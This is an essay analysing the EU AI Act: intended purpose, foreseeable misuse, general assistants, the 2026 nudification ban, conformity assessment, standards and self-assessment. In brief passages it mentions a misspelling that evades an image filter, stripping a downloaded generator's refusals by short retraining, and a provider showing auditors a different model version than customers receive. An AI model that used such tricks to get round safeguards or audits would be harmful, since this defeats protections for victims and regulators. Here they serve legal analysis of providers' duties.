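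The objection about trade-offs is strong but limited, because life and physical integrity are fundamental rights too, and product law has accepted small probabilities of death for decades. Courts also weigh many rights against other interests. The difficulty is with rights that forbid a certain kind of treatment. A falling lift can kill its passengers without treating them as inferior, but if a tool marks down an applicant for their ethnic origin, that is unlawful even if it happens only once.

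For such rights, "acceptable residual risk" can define how hard the provider must work to prevent violations, but it cannot permit the violations that remain. The AI Act's recitals support this reading, stating that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU law. A provider could therefore satisfy Article 9(5) with a hiring tool whose remaining risk of bias is small, and an applicant the tool rejected because of her ethnic origin could still win a discrimination case against the employer.

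## Intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse

A provider can't judge whether a hiring tool's remaining risk is acceptable until it knows how employers will use the tool. The AI Act defines two terms for these uses, "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". An AI system's intended purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. If it is, the provider must examine the risks from both its intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse before sale. The provider's risk analysis covers other uses only if they come to light once the system is on the market.

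### The two definitions and Article 9

Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose is the use for which the provider intends the system, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The evidence for this is what the provider says in the instructions for use, sales materials and other statements, and technical documentation, regardless of what the engineers privately had in mind.

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that does not accord with the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The European Commission points out in its draft guidelines of May 2026 that misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, so the two categories do not overlap.

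Most examples of reasonably foreseeable misuse are mundane, although the word "misuse" suggests wrongdoing. ISO 12100, the basic international standard on machine safety, lists causes such as poor concentration, reflexes when something goes wrong, and taking the "line of least resistance". Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks applications for warehouse jobs, and its instructions tell recruiters to read every application before they decide. A recruiter who is short of time and rejects the bottom half of the list unread is misusing the tool in a way any provider could foresee. So is an employer who uses it to choose managers. But few providers would foresee a school using it to rank pupils' essays.

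Article 9(2) sets out a procedure based on these definitions. The provider first identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose. It then evaluates the risks that may emerge from both that use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. After sale, it evaluates any other risks it finds in its monitoring data. Finally, it adopts measures against the risks of intended use that it identified in the first step.

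Read literally, this last step means that the provider of the hiring tool must estimate how often hurried recruiters will reject applicants without reading their applications, but need not do anything about it. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain this restriction. Other provisions partly fill the gap. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe foreseeable misuse that may lead to risks, and Article 14 requires human oversight to aim to prevent or minimise those risks.

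Recital 65 also implies that providers will take measures against misuse, because it limits what they have to do. These measures should not require additional training of the system, although the recital encourages providers to consider it. The more plausible reading is therefore that misuse calls for some action, but less than intended use does. This is a considerable concession for machine learning systems, since further training is often the most direct way to change what they do.

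### Who decides what a system is for

The provider defines the intended purpose, which gives it considerable influence over its own legal duties. The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with the consequences in two cases about medical devices, where the law defines intended purpose much as the AI Act does.

In *Brain Products* (2012), a German company tried to stop a competitor, BioSemi, from selling ActiveTwo, a system that records human brain activity. Brain Products argued that ActiveTwo was a medical device and lacked the required certification. BioSemi replied that it did not intend the system for medical use. The Court held that equipment for investigating a process in the human body is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Otherwise, sports equipment that measures how an organ is working would need medical certification too. The possibility that a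 doctor might be able to use ActiveTwo for diagnosis was therefore not enough to make it a medical device.

*Snitem* (2017) concerned Philips software that helped intensive care doctors prescribe medicines. France required such software to pass a national certification, and Philips objected that its program already carried the CE marking as a medical device. The Court held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect, for example, drug interactions or excessive doses, even if it does not act directly on the body. Software that only stores or transmits data is not a medical device, and if a program has several modules, only those with a medical purpose fall under medical device law. A manufacturer could therefore hardly avoid that law by selling a dose checker as part of an office package.

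Both judgments interpret a 1993 directive, so they do not settle the meaning of the AI Act. But they suggest that the Court would start from the provider's stated purpose and then look at what each function is for.

According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, including when the systems are agents that coordinate linked actions. A company therefore could not avoid the high-risk rules by having one agent collect applicants' data, another score it and a third send the rejections. The provider must assess the purpose before release, and a system can be high-risk even if nobody has used it yet. Having a human check the results does not change the classification either.

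In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) explain that deployers may use a high-risk system only for the purpose the provider intended, with input data that suit it. They conclude that the provider is responsible for reasonably foreseeable applications but not for arbitrary uses on data unlike anything the system was built for.

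A system's intended purpose can also change after sale. Anyone who changes it so that the system becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then help the new one with documentation and technical access, unless it "clearly specified" that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one (Article 25(2)). The AI Act therefore gives some legal effect to a provider's exclusions. Since July 2026, intended purpose has also helped to identify safety components, because a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks.

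### Whether foreseeable misuse includes crime

An employer might use the hiring tool to weed out applicants of a certain religion. This is predictable and illegal. The provider has to plan for it if foreseeable use includes unlawful behaviour, but EU texts differ on whether it does.

| Text | Legal force | Behaviour that counts | Limited to lawful behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Guide (2022) | Guidance | "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour" | Yes |
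| Machinery Regulation (2023) | Binding | "readily predictable human behaviour" that departs from the instructions | No |
| AI Act, Article 3(13) | Binding | "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", or interaction with other systems, that departs from the intended purpose | No |

Under the Blue Guide, manufacturers should consider how an average user might use a product, as well as the use they intend. The guide excludes unlawful behaviour, so a manufacturer who followed it would not have to plan for criminal use.

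The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, could not easily make the same distinction. A worker who removes a guard to clear a jam faster often breaks workplace safety rules, but the machine's designer must still anticipate this kind of misuse. The regulation requires guards that are hard to bypass. It also requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation.

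The AI Act's definition does not mention lawfulness either. A court might still apply the Blue Guide's lawfulness limit, since the high-risk rules belong to the same family of laws. But that would exclude almost all misuse from the definition, including both the bigot and the hurried recruiter, who is the most ordinary example. Deployers of high-risk systems have a legal duty to follow the instructions for use, so a deployer who departs from the intended purpose will usually be acting unlawfully.

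The July 2026 amendment further supports reading "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to include crimes. It uses the term in a ban in Article 5 of the Act that covers systems capable of generating child sexual abuse material, which is typically a crime to generate. The same defined term can hardly exclude crimes in Article 9.

Criminal misuse therefore seems to count as reasonably foreseeable misuse, but Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems. The provider of a high-risk hiring tool must consider that an employer may use it to discriminate, while the provider of a general assistant that is not high-risk has no duty under Article 9 to consider how fraudsters might use it. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its intended purpose. Providers do not list fraud as an intended purpose in their instructions, so a system can be very useful to criminals without being high-risk.

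*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the AI Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, whereas the code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive measures against it under the Act's separate rules for the largest models.

### Why a kitchen knife is legally safe

A kitchen knife is the classic example of a product that is legally safe although people stab each other with it. Stabbings are foreseeable in the ordinary sense, since anyone who sells millions of knives can be nearly certain that someone will use one in a crime.

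A knife can count as a safe product even though it can be used to stab someone. The Blue Guide's explanation is that stabbing is unlawful, so manufacturers don't have to consider it. Another explanation is that a product can be safe despite risks that its use makes unavoidable, and no design can make a sharp blade cut only food. The two explanations have different consequences for AI.

If criminal misuse does not count in judging a product's safety, an AI provider can ignore it just as a knife maker can. If it does count, but a knife is still considered safe because its risk is inseparable from its usefulness, the result for AI depends on whether the provider can separate the two. They may be partly separable even in knives, since some manufacturers sell kitchen knives with rounded tips, which still chop vegetables but are much harder to stab with. However, the existence of this safer design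 does not by itself make the pointed knife legally dangerous.

Misuse is often easier to separate from intended use in software than in physical products. An image generator can refuse to undress a photograph of a real person and still draw landscapes. A company that runs the generator on its own servers can also detect repeated attempts and close the account, whereas a knife maker has no comparable control after the sale. Separation is harder when the same output serves both uses. An assistant that explains how a common computer vulnerability works helps both the administrator who wants to fix it and the attacker who wants to exploit it, and there may be no reliable way to tell which of them is asking.

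Criminal law and, in some countries, age limits on sales also deal with knife crime. Leaving misuse to these other laws is sensible when the criminal is easy to identify and product design can do little, but less convincing when one provider could prevent thousands of offences by changing a filter, while the police would have to find thousands of offenders.

### General-purpose assistants

The concept of intended purpose works best for products with a fairly narrow use. A general-purpose assistant may both draft a birthday speech and rank job applicants, but only the ranking is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Its provider might prefer to describe its purpose only as "helping with everyday tasks".

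Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines would treat a system as intended for high-risk uses, and therefore as high-risk, if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its application or exclude those uses. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. The relevant evidence includes contracts, terms of service and usage policies, as well as instructions and sales materials.

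An exclusion in the terms of service does not protect a provider whose examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Limits should be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials. For example, a company could not rely on a term forbidding the use of its assistant for recruitment if its website features a satisfied personnel manager who used it to cut 400 applications to ten.

A strict reading of paragraph 12 would make nearly every general assistant high-risk. Companies advertise these products for work of all kinds, and the same product can often mark exams, assess loan applications or summarise evidence for a judge. All of these uses are feasible and foreseeable. The high-risk list has eight areas, from education to border control, and the provider would have to meet the requirements for each relevant use. As Frohnapfel and colleagues explain, the accuracy the Act requires depends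 on the intended purpose. A provider might show that its assistant marks school essays accurately enough, but it would still have to do the same for credit checks and asylum applications. Providers would probably either produce a great deal of paperwork about rare uses or not offer general assistants to European customers.

Paragraph 12 also creates a legal difficulty because it uses foreseeability to help decide what a system's purpose is, whereas the AI Act treats foreseeable use outside the provider's purpose as misuse. This blurs a distinction that the same guidelines draw two paragraphs earlier. In *Brain Products*, the possibility of medical use did not create a medical purpose. Article 25 also makes anyone who changes a general-purpose system's purpose to a high-risk one responsible as the new provider, which assumes that some of these systems are not high-risk when they reach the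 market.

The Commission's defenders can reply that providers are free to set real limits on how their systems are used. A company that does not want the duties attached to recruitment can exclude recruitment in its terms, contracts and documentation, and remove the personnel manager from its website. It could also build the assistant to decline to rank applicants. Article 25 would still apply to an employer who repurposed the assistant anyway. Article 6(3) also exempts systems in a listed area from high-risk status if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts a system that profiles people.

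This reply is convincing where the marketing contradicts the small print. The definition of intended purpose includes promotional materials, so if a provider advertises its system for recruitment, recruitment is an intended purpose even if its small print says otherwise. The reply is weaker where the provider never mentions recruitment. Article 3(12) refers to a use "specified" in the provider's information, and it is doubtful whether an offer to help with "any task" specifies the ranking of job applicants. A court could reasonably decide either way, and would have to weigh the wording against the risk that vague advertising becomes the easiest way to avoid the high-risk rules.

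Real limits on a system's use also shift legal duties to others instead of removing them. If an assistant's provider effectively excludes recruitment, a small firm that uses the assistant to select staff may become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties it is poorly equipped to meet. The original provider would not have to hand over its documentation, because it had clearly ruled out turning the assistant into a high-risk system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how Article 25 divides these responsibilities.

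Paragraph 12 was apparently still a draft in early December 2026. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's blog post, the Commission extended the consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Secure Privacy nevertheless expects national authorities to start from the guidelines, so a provider that disagrees will need to document its reasons carefully.

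### The 2026 ban on intimate images and child sexual abuse material

The EU no longer relies on high-risk classification for two kinds of output. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited certain systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Article 5(1a) specifies when a provider breaks the ban.

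The simple case is a system whose intended purpose is to produce such material, such as an app sold for undressing people in photographs. But the ban also applies to a system with an innocent purpose if all of the following are true:

- Its design, training, capabilities or user-facing functions make the prohibited output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- Users can obtain that output without significant technical modification.
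- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably, taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

A provider may not put a photo editor on the market without safeguards if a user can upload a picture of a colleague, type "remove the dress" and regularly get a realistic nude. This applies even if the provider intends the editor only to let shoppers see themselves in different clothes. A one-off result would probably not trigger this rule, because it would not be reproducible.

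Suppose the provider blocks the words "remove the dress", and users discover that a misspelling gets past the filter. Under the recitals to the amendment, safeguards must take account of reasonably foreseeable circumvention that does not involve significant technical modification, which clearly includes a misspelling. The European Parliament and Council therefore expect providers to anticipate people who deliberately try to defeat the safeguards.

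The safeguards must work "reliably", but they do not have to be perfect. According to the recitals, they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Examples include cleaning the training data, filtering requests and results, detecting abuse, and refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests. This departs from Recital 65 of the original Act, under which measures against foreseeable misuse of high-risk systems should not require additional training. For intimate images, a provider may have to train the model further before it can sell the system.

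The ban extends the older notion of foreseeable misuse in several other ways. It covers any AI system, high-risk or not. It makes inadequate protection against misuse a reason to keep the product off the market, without separately weighing the product's benefits against the remaining risk. The safeguards must also enable the provider to correct misuse that has already occurred, whereas a knife maker does not have to track how customers use its knives. A comparable rule for knives would forbid the sale of pointed blades unless the manufacturer had taken all reasonable precautions against stabbing and kept improving those precautions as attackers found ways around them.

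Machine designers have long had to anticipate misuse, such as workers bypassing safety guards. But those workers mostly endanger themselves and their colleagues while trying to get a job done. Someone who uses an AI system to make a fake nude from a colleague's photograph intends the harm, and the victim may never have used or even heard of the system.

The provider's duty matters more because the ban on use is narrow. The ban applies only to deployers who use a system for the purpose of producing the prohibited material, so it does not cover accidental output. It also does not cover people acting privately, because they are not deployers. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home may be committing a crime under national law but is not breaking the AI Act, which can hold only the provider responsible.

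The hardest cases will probably involve systems that people can download and alter. A user who rebuilds a model in a laboratory has made a significant technical modification. It is less clear whether the same applies to a user who removes a downloaded image generator's refusals by following a short online guide and retraining it for an hour. Neither the article nor the recitals define "significant". The recitals only state that corrective measures must be reasonable for the specific system and the way its provider released it, for example as open source. If the test is how much the software changes, an hour's retraining may well count as significant. If the test is how much effort and skill the user needs, the same retraining could count as foreseeable circumvention, and some open releases would be very difficult to defend.

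Legislators could write a strict rule partly because they could describe the prohibited output quite precisely. The recitals exclude cartoonish bodies, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, and edits that only adjust the brightness of an existing nude. Consent can still be hard to verify, but a tester can usually tell whether a picture fits the description. Text that helps a fraudster is much harder to define, because the same paragraph may also help the intended victims protect themselves. The ban is a precedent for holding providers responsible for deliberate misuse, but similar bans would be hard to write for some other kinds of harm.

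Enforcement has barely begun. The European Commission's press release *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2 December 2026) gives a maximum fine of €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission also used its powers under a separate law on online platforms to ask Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep nudification apps off their services. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports on research, commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament, which found that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online on the first afternoon of the ban. The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be down. Together the ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU.

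These figures cover a single day and are little evidence of whether the ban will work. They also concern the easier cases to enforce, since the operator of a site that offers nudification as its service can hardly deny the site's intended purpose. For ordinary image generators, authorities will have to decide which tricks a provider should have foreseen and which safeguards were good enough. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

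## Conformity: how a product is shown to meet the rules

Authorities will mostly judge a photo editor's safeguards after the editor goes on sale. For lifts, medical devices and high-risk AI systems, the law also requires a conformity assessment before sale. The assessment ends with a declaration that the product complies with the rules, which is a narrower claim than saying the product is safe.

### How a private standard gains legal effect

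Most manufacturers follow harmonised standards to show that their products meet the essential requirements. The Commission requests a standard from the standards organisations, whose committees draft the text. Interested parties can comment on the draft during a public enquiry. The Commission then assesses the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The standard gives a presumption of conformity only once that reference is published.

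In February 2026, the European Commission described its criteria for standards in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible, so that anyone can verify compliance objectively. Its requirements should concern the product rather than the manufacturer's competence or resources. If a member state or the European Parliament thinks a cited standard falls short of the law, it can object formally. The Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to that standard.

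### Modules A to H

The 2008 Decision behind the New Legislative Framework lists assessment procedures, called modules. Each product law specifies which modules a manufacturer may use, and laws for riskier products generally require more outside involvement.

| Module | What happens | Where a notified body comes in |
|---|---|---|
| A | The manufacturer checks design and production itself | Nowhere |
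| B | A notified body examines the design, usually with a specimen | Design; the manufacturer must add C, D, E or F for production |
| C | The manufacturer ensures that its products match the type approved under B | Nowhere in production |
| D | A notified body approves and audits the quality system for production and final testing | Production |
| E | A notified body approves and audits the quality system for final inspection and testing only | End of production |
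| F | A notified body tests every product or a statistical sample | End of production |
| G | A notified body examines one individual product | Design and production of that item |
| H | A notified body approves and audits the quality system for design, production and testing | Design and production, through the quality system |

Some modules have variants. For instance, A1 and A2 add supervised product tests to module A, and H1 adds a design examination to module H. The manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, but a member state must first have checked the body's competence and independence.

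The modules treat design and production as separate stages because a factory can build a good design badly. Production matters much less for software because producing software mostly consists of copying files. The AI Act has only two procedures of its own. In the first, internal control, the provider checks its own quality management, documentation and design, much as in module A. In the second, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, much as in module H1.

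After either procedure, the provider signs the EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the AI system, lists the standards the provider relied on and states that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. The provider must keep the declaration for ten years. The provider also affixes the CE marking, which can be digital if the system exists only as software.

### The requirements for a high-risk AI system

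Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain the essential requirements that the provider has to meet.

| Article | Subject | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout the system's life |
| 10 | Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Write it before sale and keep it up to date |
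| 12 | Record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs relevant events automatically |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Explain the system's capabilities, limits and proper use |
| 14 | Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of each and maintain it |

Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI systems. The July 2026 amendment lets all small and medium-sized companies meet this duty in a simplified way, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest.

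### Turning "appropriate accuracy" into a test

Article 15 does not specify how accurate a system must be. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined in advance, but it sets no numerical values either. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as an error, who determines the right answer, how many errors are too many and how certain the result must be.

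Suppose a hiring tool screens applications for warehouse jobs to reject unqualified applicants. All the figures in this example are invented. The provider defines an error as the rejection of a qualified applicant and asks three experienced recruiters to decide who is qualified. It sets the maximum error rate at 5%, to be shown with 95% confidence. It then runs the tool on applications from 1,000 qualified people, none of which it used in training, and the tool rejects 30.

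The observed error rate is 3%, but a different 1,000 applications would have given a slightly different figure. The usual statistical calculation puts the upper limit of the true rate at about 4%, so the tool passes. If the provider had tested only 100 applications and the tool had rejected three, the observed rate would also have been 3%, but the upper limit would have been about 7.6% and the tool would have failed. If a standard set a threshold without specifying the required certainty, the provider could largely determine whether the tool passed.

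Robustness needs a different test. The provider could resubmit the same 1,000 applications with typing errors and unusual layouts, and pass the tool only if its decision changes in no more than 1% of cases.

These choices make the legal phrase testable, but they aren't all technical. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 applicants were over 55 and that the tool wrongly rejected nine of them, compared with 21 of the 900 younger people. The error rates are 9% and 2.3%, so a tool that passes the overall test wrongly rejects older applicants almost four times as often. Statistics can't determine how large a difference the law should tolerate. The reference answers may also be wrong. If the three recruiters undervalue foreign qualifications, a tool that copies their prejudice will look accurate.

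### Which systems need an outside assessor

The AI Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In seven of them, including education, employment, credit, policing and migration, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body. This applies to the hiring tool.

The eighth area is biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces from a distance. The provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements. It must use a notified body if those standards do not exist or if it has followed them only in part. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority replaces the notified body. Publishing more standards will therefore reduce compulsory outside scrutiny in this area.

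For AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, manufacturers follow the procedure in the sector's own law. Some sector laws let manufacturers who follow harmonised standards avoid assessment by a notified body. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in the recitals to the July 2026 amendment that manufacturers keep this option when a product has a high-risk AI component. If an AI system in such a product is also on the list of high-risk uses, the sector procedure still takes priority.

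The amendment also made the Commission an outside assessor. When the Commission's AI Office supervises an AI system that needs third-party assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment before sale. This could apply to a biometric system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission would then approve the system and later police it, two roles that product law normally separates.

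Notified bodies already designated under other product laws, such as the one on medical devices, may under certain conditions assess high-risk AI in the products those laws cover for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules for these products apply, so a body that wants to do this work after that needs a designation under the AI Act. The amendment introduced codes for different products and AI technologies so that a state can limit a body's designation to the kinds of system that body understands.

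### The European AI standards in late 2026

By early December 2026, providers could rely on one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286 on quality management. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took legal effect on 14 October after the Commission published its reference, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

EN 18286 supports compliance with Article 17, which concerns how a company organises its work. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) says the standard "changes everything", but its effect on the provider of the hiring tool is more limited. The provider can have excellent procedures for testing accuracy and still have no agreed figure for how accurate its tool must be.

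The Commission had already decided that providers could not use an existing international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, because the standard and the AI Act differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and in what their management systems are for. ISO management standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A biased hiring tool that never caused its maker any trouble might pose little risk in that sense, but it could do considerable harm to applicants.

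The other standards are late partly because the work is new. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, pointed out that the EU was asking for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. The responsible committee, Joint Technical Committee 21, is also among the largest and most diverse in the history of European standardisation, and it works by consensus. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

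In October 2025, the two organisations adopted emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to the law firm CMS, critics objected that a smaller drafting group and shorter procedures weakened the principle of consensus, and some drafters expected serious harm to the process. With less than a month of that quarter left, most of the standards have not yet been published.

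This delay was one of the main reasons legislators postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. The final law has fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only gained time and left its excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The extra time could still be useful if the committee finishes its work. If it doesn't, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules, which also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so but was considering guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help providers understand the law but wouldn't give them the same legal protection.

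### The PIP breast implants

Until 2010, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with the CE marking. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved and regularly audited its quality system under a procedure for medical devices that closely resembled module H. In March 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants.

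Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Its auditors had made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, but had never inspected the company's business records or ordered a test of the implants. Schmitt argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the medical devices directive gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. However, a notified body had to act with due diligence, and if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all steps necessary to fulfil its obligations under the directive. The Court also held that notified bodies serve to protect the patients who receive the devices, but it left national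 law to decide when those patients could get compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year, but French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland liable to other patients in 2021.

The ruling reflects what an auditor can learn from examining a quality system, which is how a company plans to make its products and some evidence that it follows the plan. A company can deceive the auditor with false records unless someone also examines the products. The EU therefore changed the law with its Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples.

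An AI provider could commit a similar fraud more easily. PIP had to hide barrels of silicone before each visit, but a company that runs its AI on its own servers could show the assessor one version and, seconds later, give customers another. Under the AI Act's procedure, a notified body can obtain access to the training and test data, carry out its own tests and, if other means are not enough, examine the model itself. It must also audit the provider periodically. These powers would expose many false claims in the documentation, but only repeated tests of the version customers use would reveal such a switch.

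### When a compliant product is still dangerous

A certificate is evidence that a product complies with the law, but it can be wrong. PIP's implants had certificates but did not comply, because they were not made of the approved material.

A product can comply fully and still be dangerous. The people who wrote the standard may have overlooked a hazard, or the product may be used in conditions that nobody expected. EU product laws therefore let authorities act against compliant products that present a risk. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, if a national authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that it complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require the provider or another responsible company to remove the risk. The Commission then reviews whether the national measure is justified.

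Suppose the hiring tool meets every applicable standard, but an authority finds that it gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment history, many of whom had been ill or had cared for children. The provider's declaration of conformity would not end the case, and the provider would still have to correct the tool.

A product can also be safe without complying with the rules. A lift with two sound ropes and a working safety device does not comply if the installer never wrote the technical documentation. The authority can order the installer to correct this, even though passengers are in no more danger than in a lift that complies.

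Compliance therefore gives a provider a strong starting position and the right to sell throughout the EU, but it is not a final ruling that the product is safe. Article 82 has a practical weakness, because an authority can use it only after learning of the danger, and rejected applicants are unlikely to report a pattern they can't see.

### Private committees and public values

In the hiring example, someone had to decide how many qualified applicants a tool may wrongly reject and whether to measure this separately for older people. Critics object that harmonised standards leave such decisions to private organisations. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the public could not find out who the experts represented.

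The complaint about secrecy is well founded. The Commission confirmed that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. A code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

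The evidence on influence is less clear. A survey of the committee's experts found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. But it is unclear how many of the independent experts also advise companies, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to name their clients. Small businesses and consumers are represented. An association of small firms leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC helped to draft the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

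The Commission's main reply is that it controls the start and end of the process, because it writes the request and decides whether to cite the result. Seven of its officials also follow the committee's work without voting. It considers a strong role for industry reasonable because the work requires technical expertise and companies are the main users of standards. However, the Commission cannot change a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements and the drafters have followed the correct procedure.

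The EU's courts have moved closer to the critics. In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission interprets this as applying only to standards already cited in the Official Journal, by which time the important choices have been made. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public should also see minutes and lists of participants.

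The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. Two days later, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho still called for more openness in the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). More openness would help the public see who made a choice, but it would not make a committee of experts accountable to voters. It would be better for the Commission or the legislature to set at least the limits on unequal treatment, and for the committee to work out how to measure it.

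### Self-assessment

A company can certify its own hiring tool, although a lift needs an outside assessor. This may seem odd, because the provider wants to sell the tool and also chooses the tests. With most standards missing, it may also have to choose the pass mark. Even an honest provider can easily overestimate its own product. If the provider is dishonest, it can hope that nobody asks for its documentation.

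Recital 125 of the AI Act supports self-assessment for these uses, limiting outside assessment at least in an initial phase because professional certifiers have little experience with the different risks involved. A certifier who doesn't understand hiring software well could add cost and give a false sense of security. Even an experienced notified body can miss a fraud for years, as happened with PIP. Self-assessment is also normal in product law, and it carries legal risks for the provider. Authorities can demand the documentation and test the system, and a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

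These replies are stronger for ordinary products than for AI that makes decisions about people. If a manufacturer wrongly judges a toaster safe, some toasters catch fire, customers complain, and the authorities know which product to investigate. An applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool usually receives only a rejection email, which doesn't reveal the mistake. Self-assessment depends on somebody discovering mistakes later, so it is least reliable where mistakes stay hidden. Outside checks on a random sample of self-assessed systems would address this and cost less than certifying every system. Market surveillance authorities could carry out these checks under their existing powers if they had enough qualified staff.

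### Systems that change after sale

Conformity assessment examines a system at one moment, but a provider may update an AI system every week, and some systems keep learning while people use them. A certificate issued in March may therefore no longer describe the system in use in June.

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose for which it was assessed. If somebody else makes the change and the system remains high-risk, that person becomes the provider. Older systems are exempt until their design changes significantly, and Recital 177 treats such a change as equivalent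 in substance to a substantial modification. The same test therefore determines whether a hiring tool already on sale in 2027 comes under the rules.

A provider can plan changes in advance. Suppose the documentation for the hiring tool states that the provider will retrain it each month on new applications, repeat the accuracy test and release the update only if the error rate stays below 5%. Updates that follow this plan do not require a new assessment. The tool probably does need a new assessment if the provider replaces its language model with one from another company, which the plan does not mention, and the change affects accuracy.

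This is sensible for routine updates, but it gives the provider an incentive to describe future changes as broadly as possible. A plan to "improve performance with new models and data" would cover almost anything. The exception is meant to let the assessor examine the changes in advance, so a plan should count only if it is specific enough for someone to test its effects, though for most listed uses the assessor is the provider itself.

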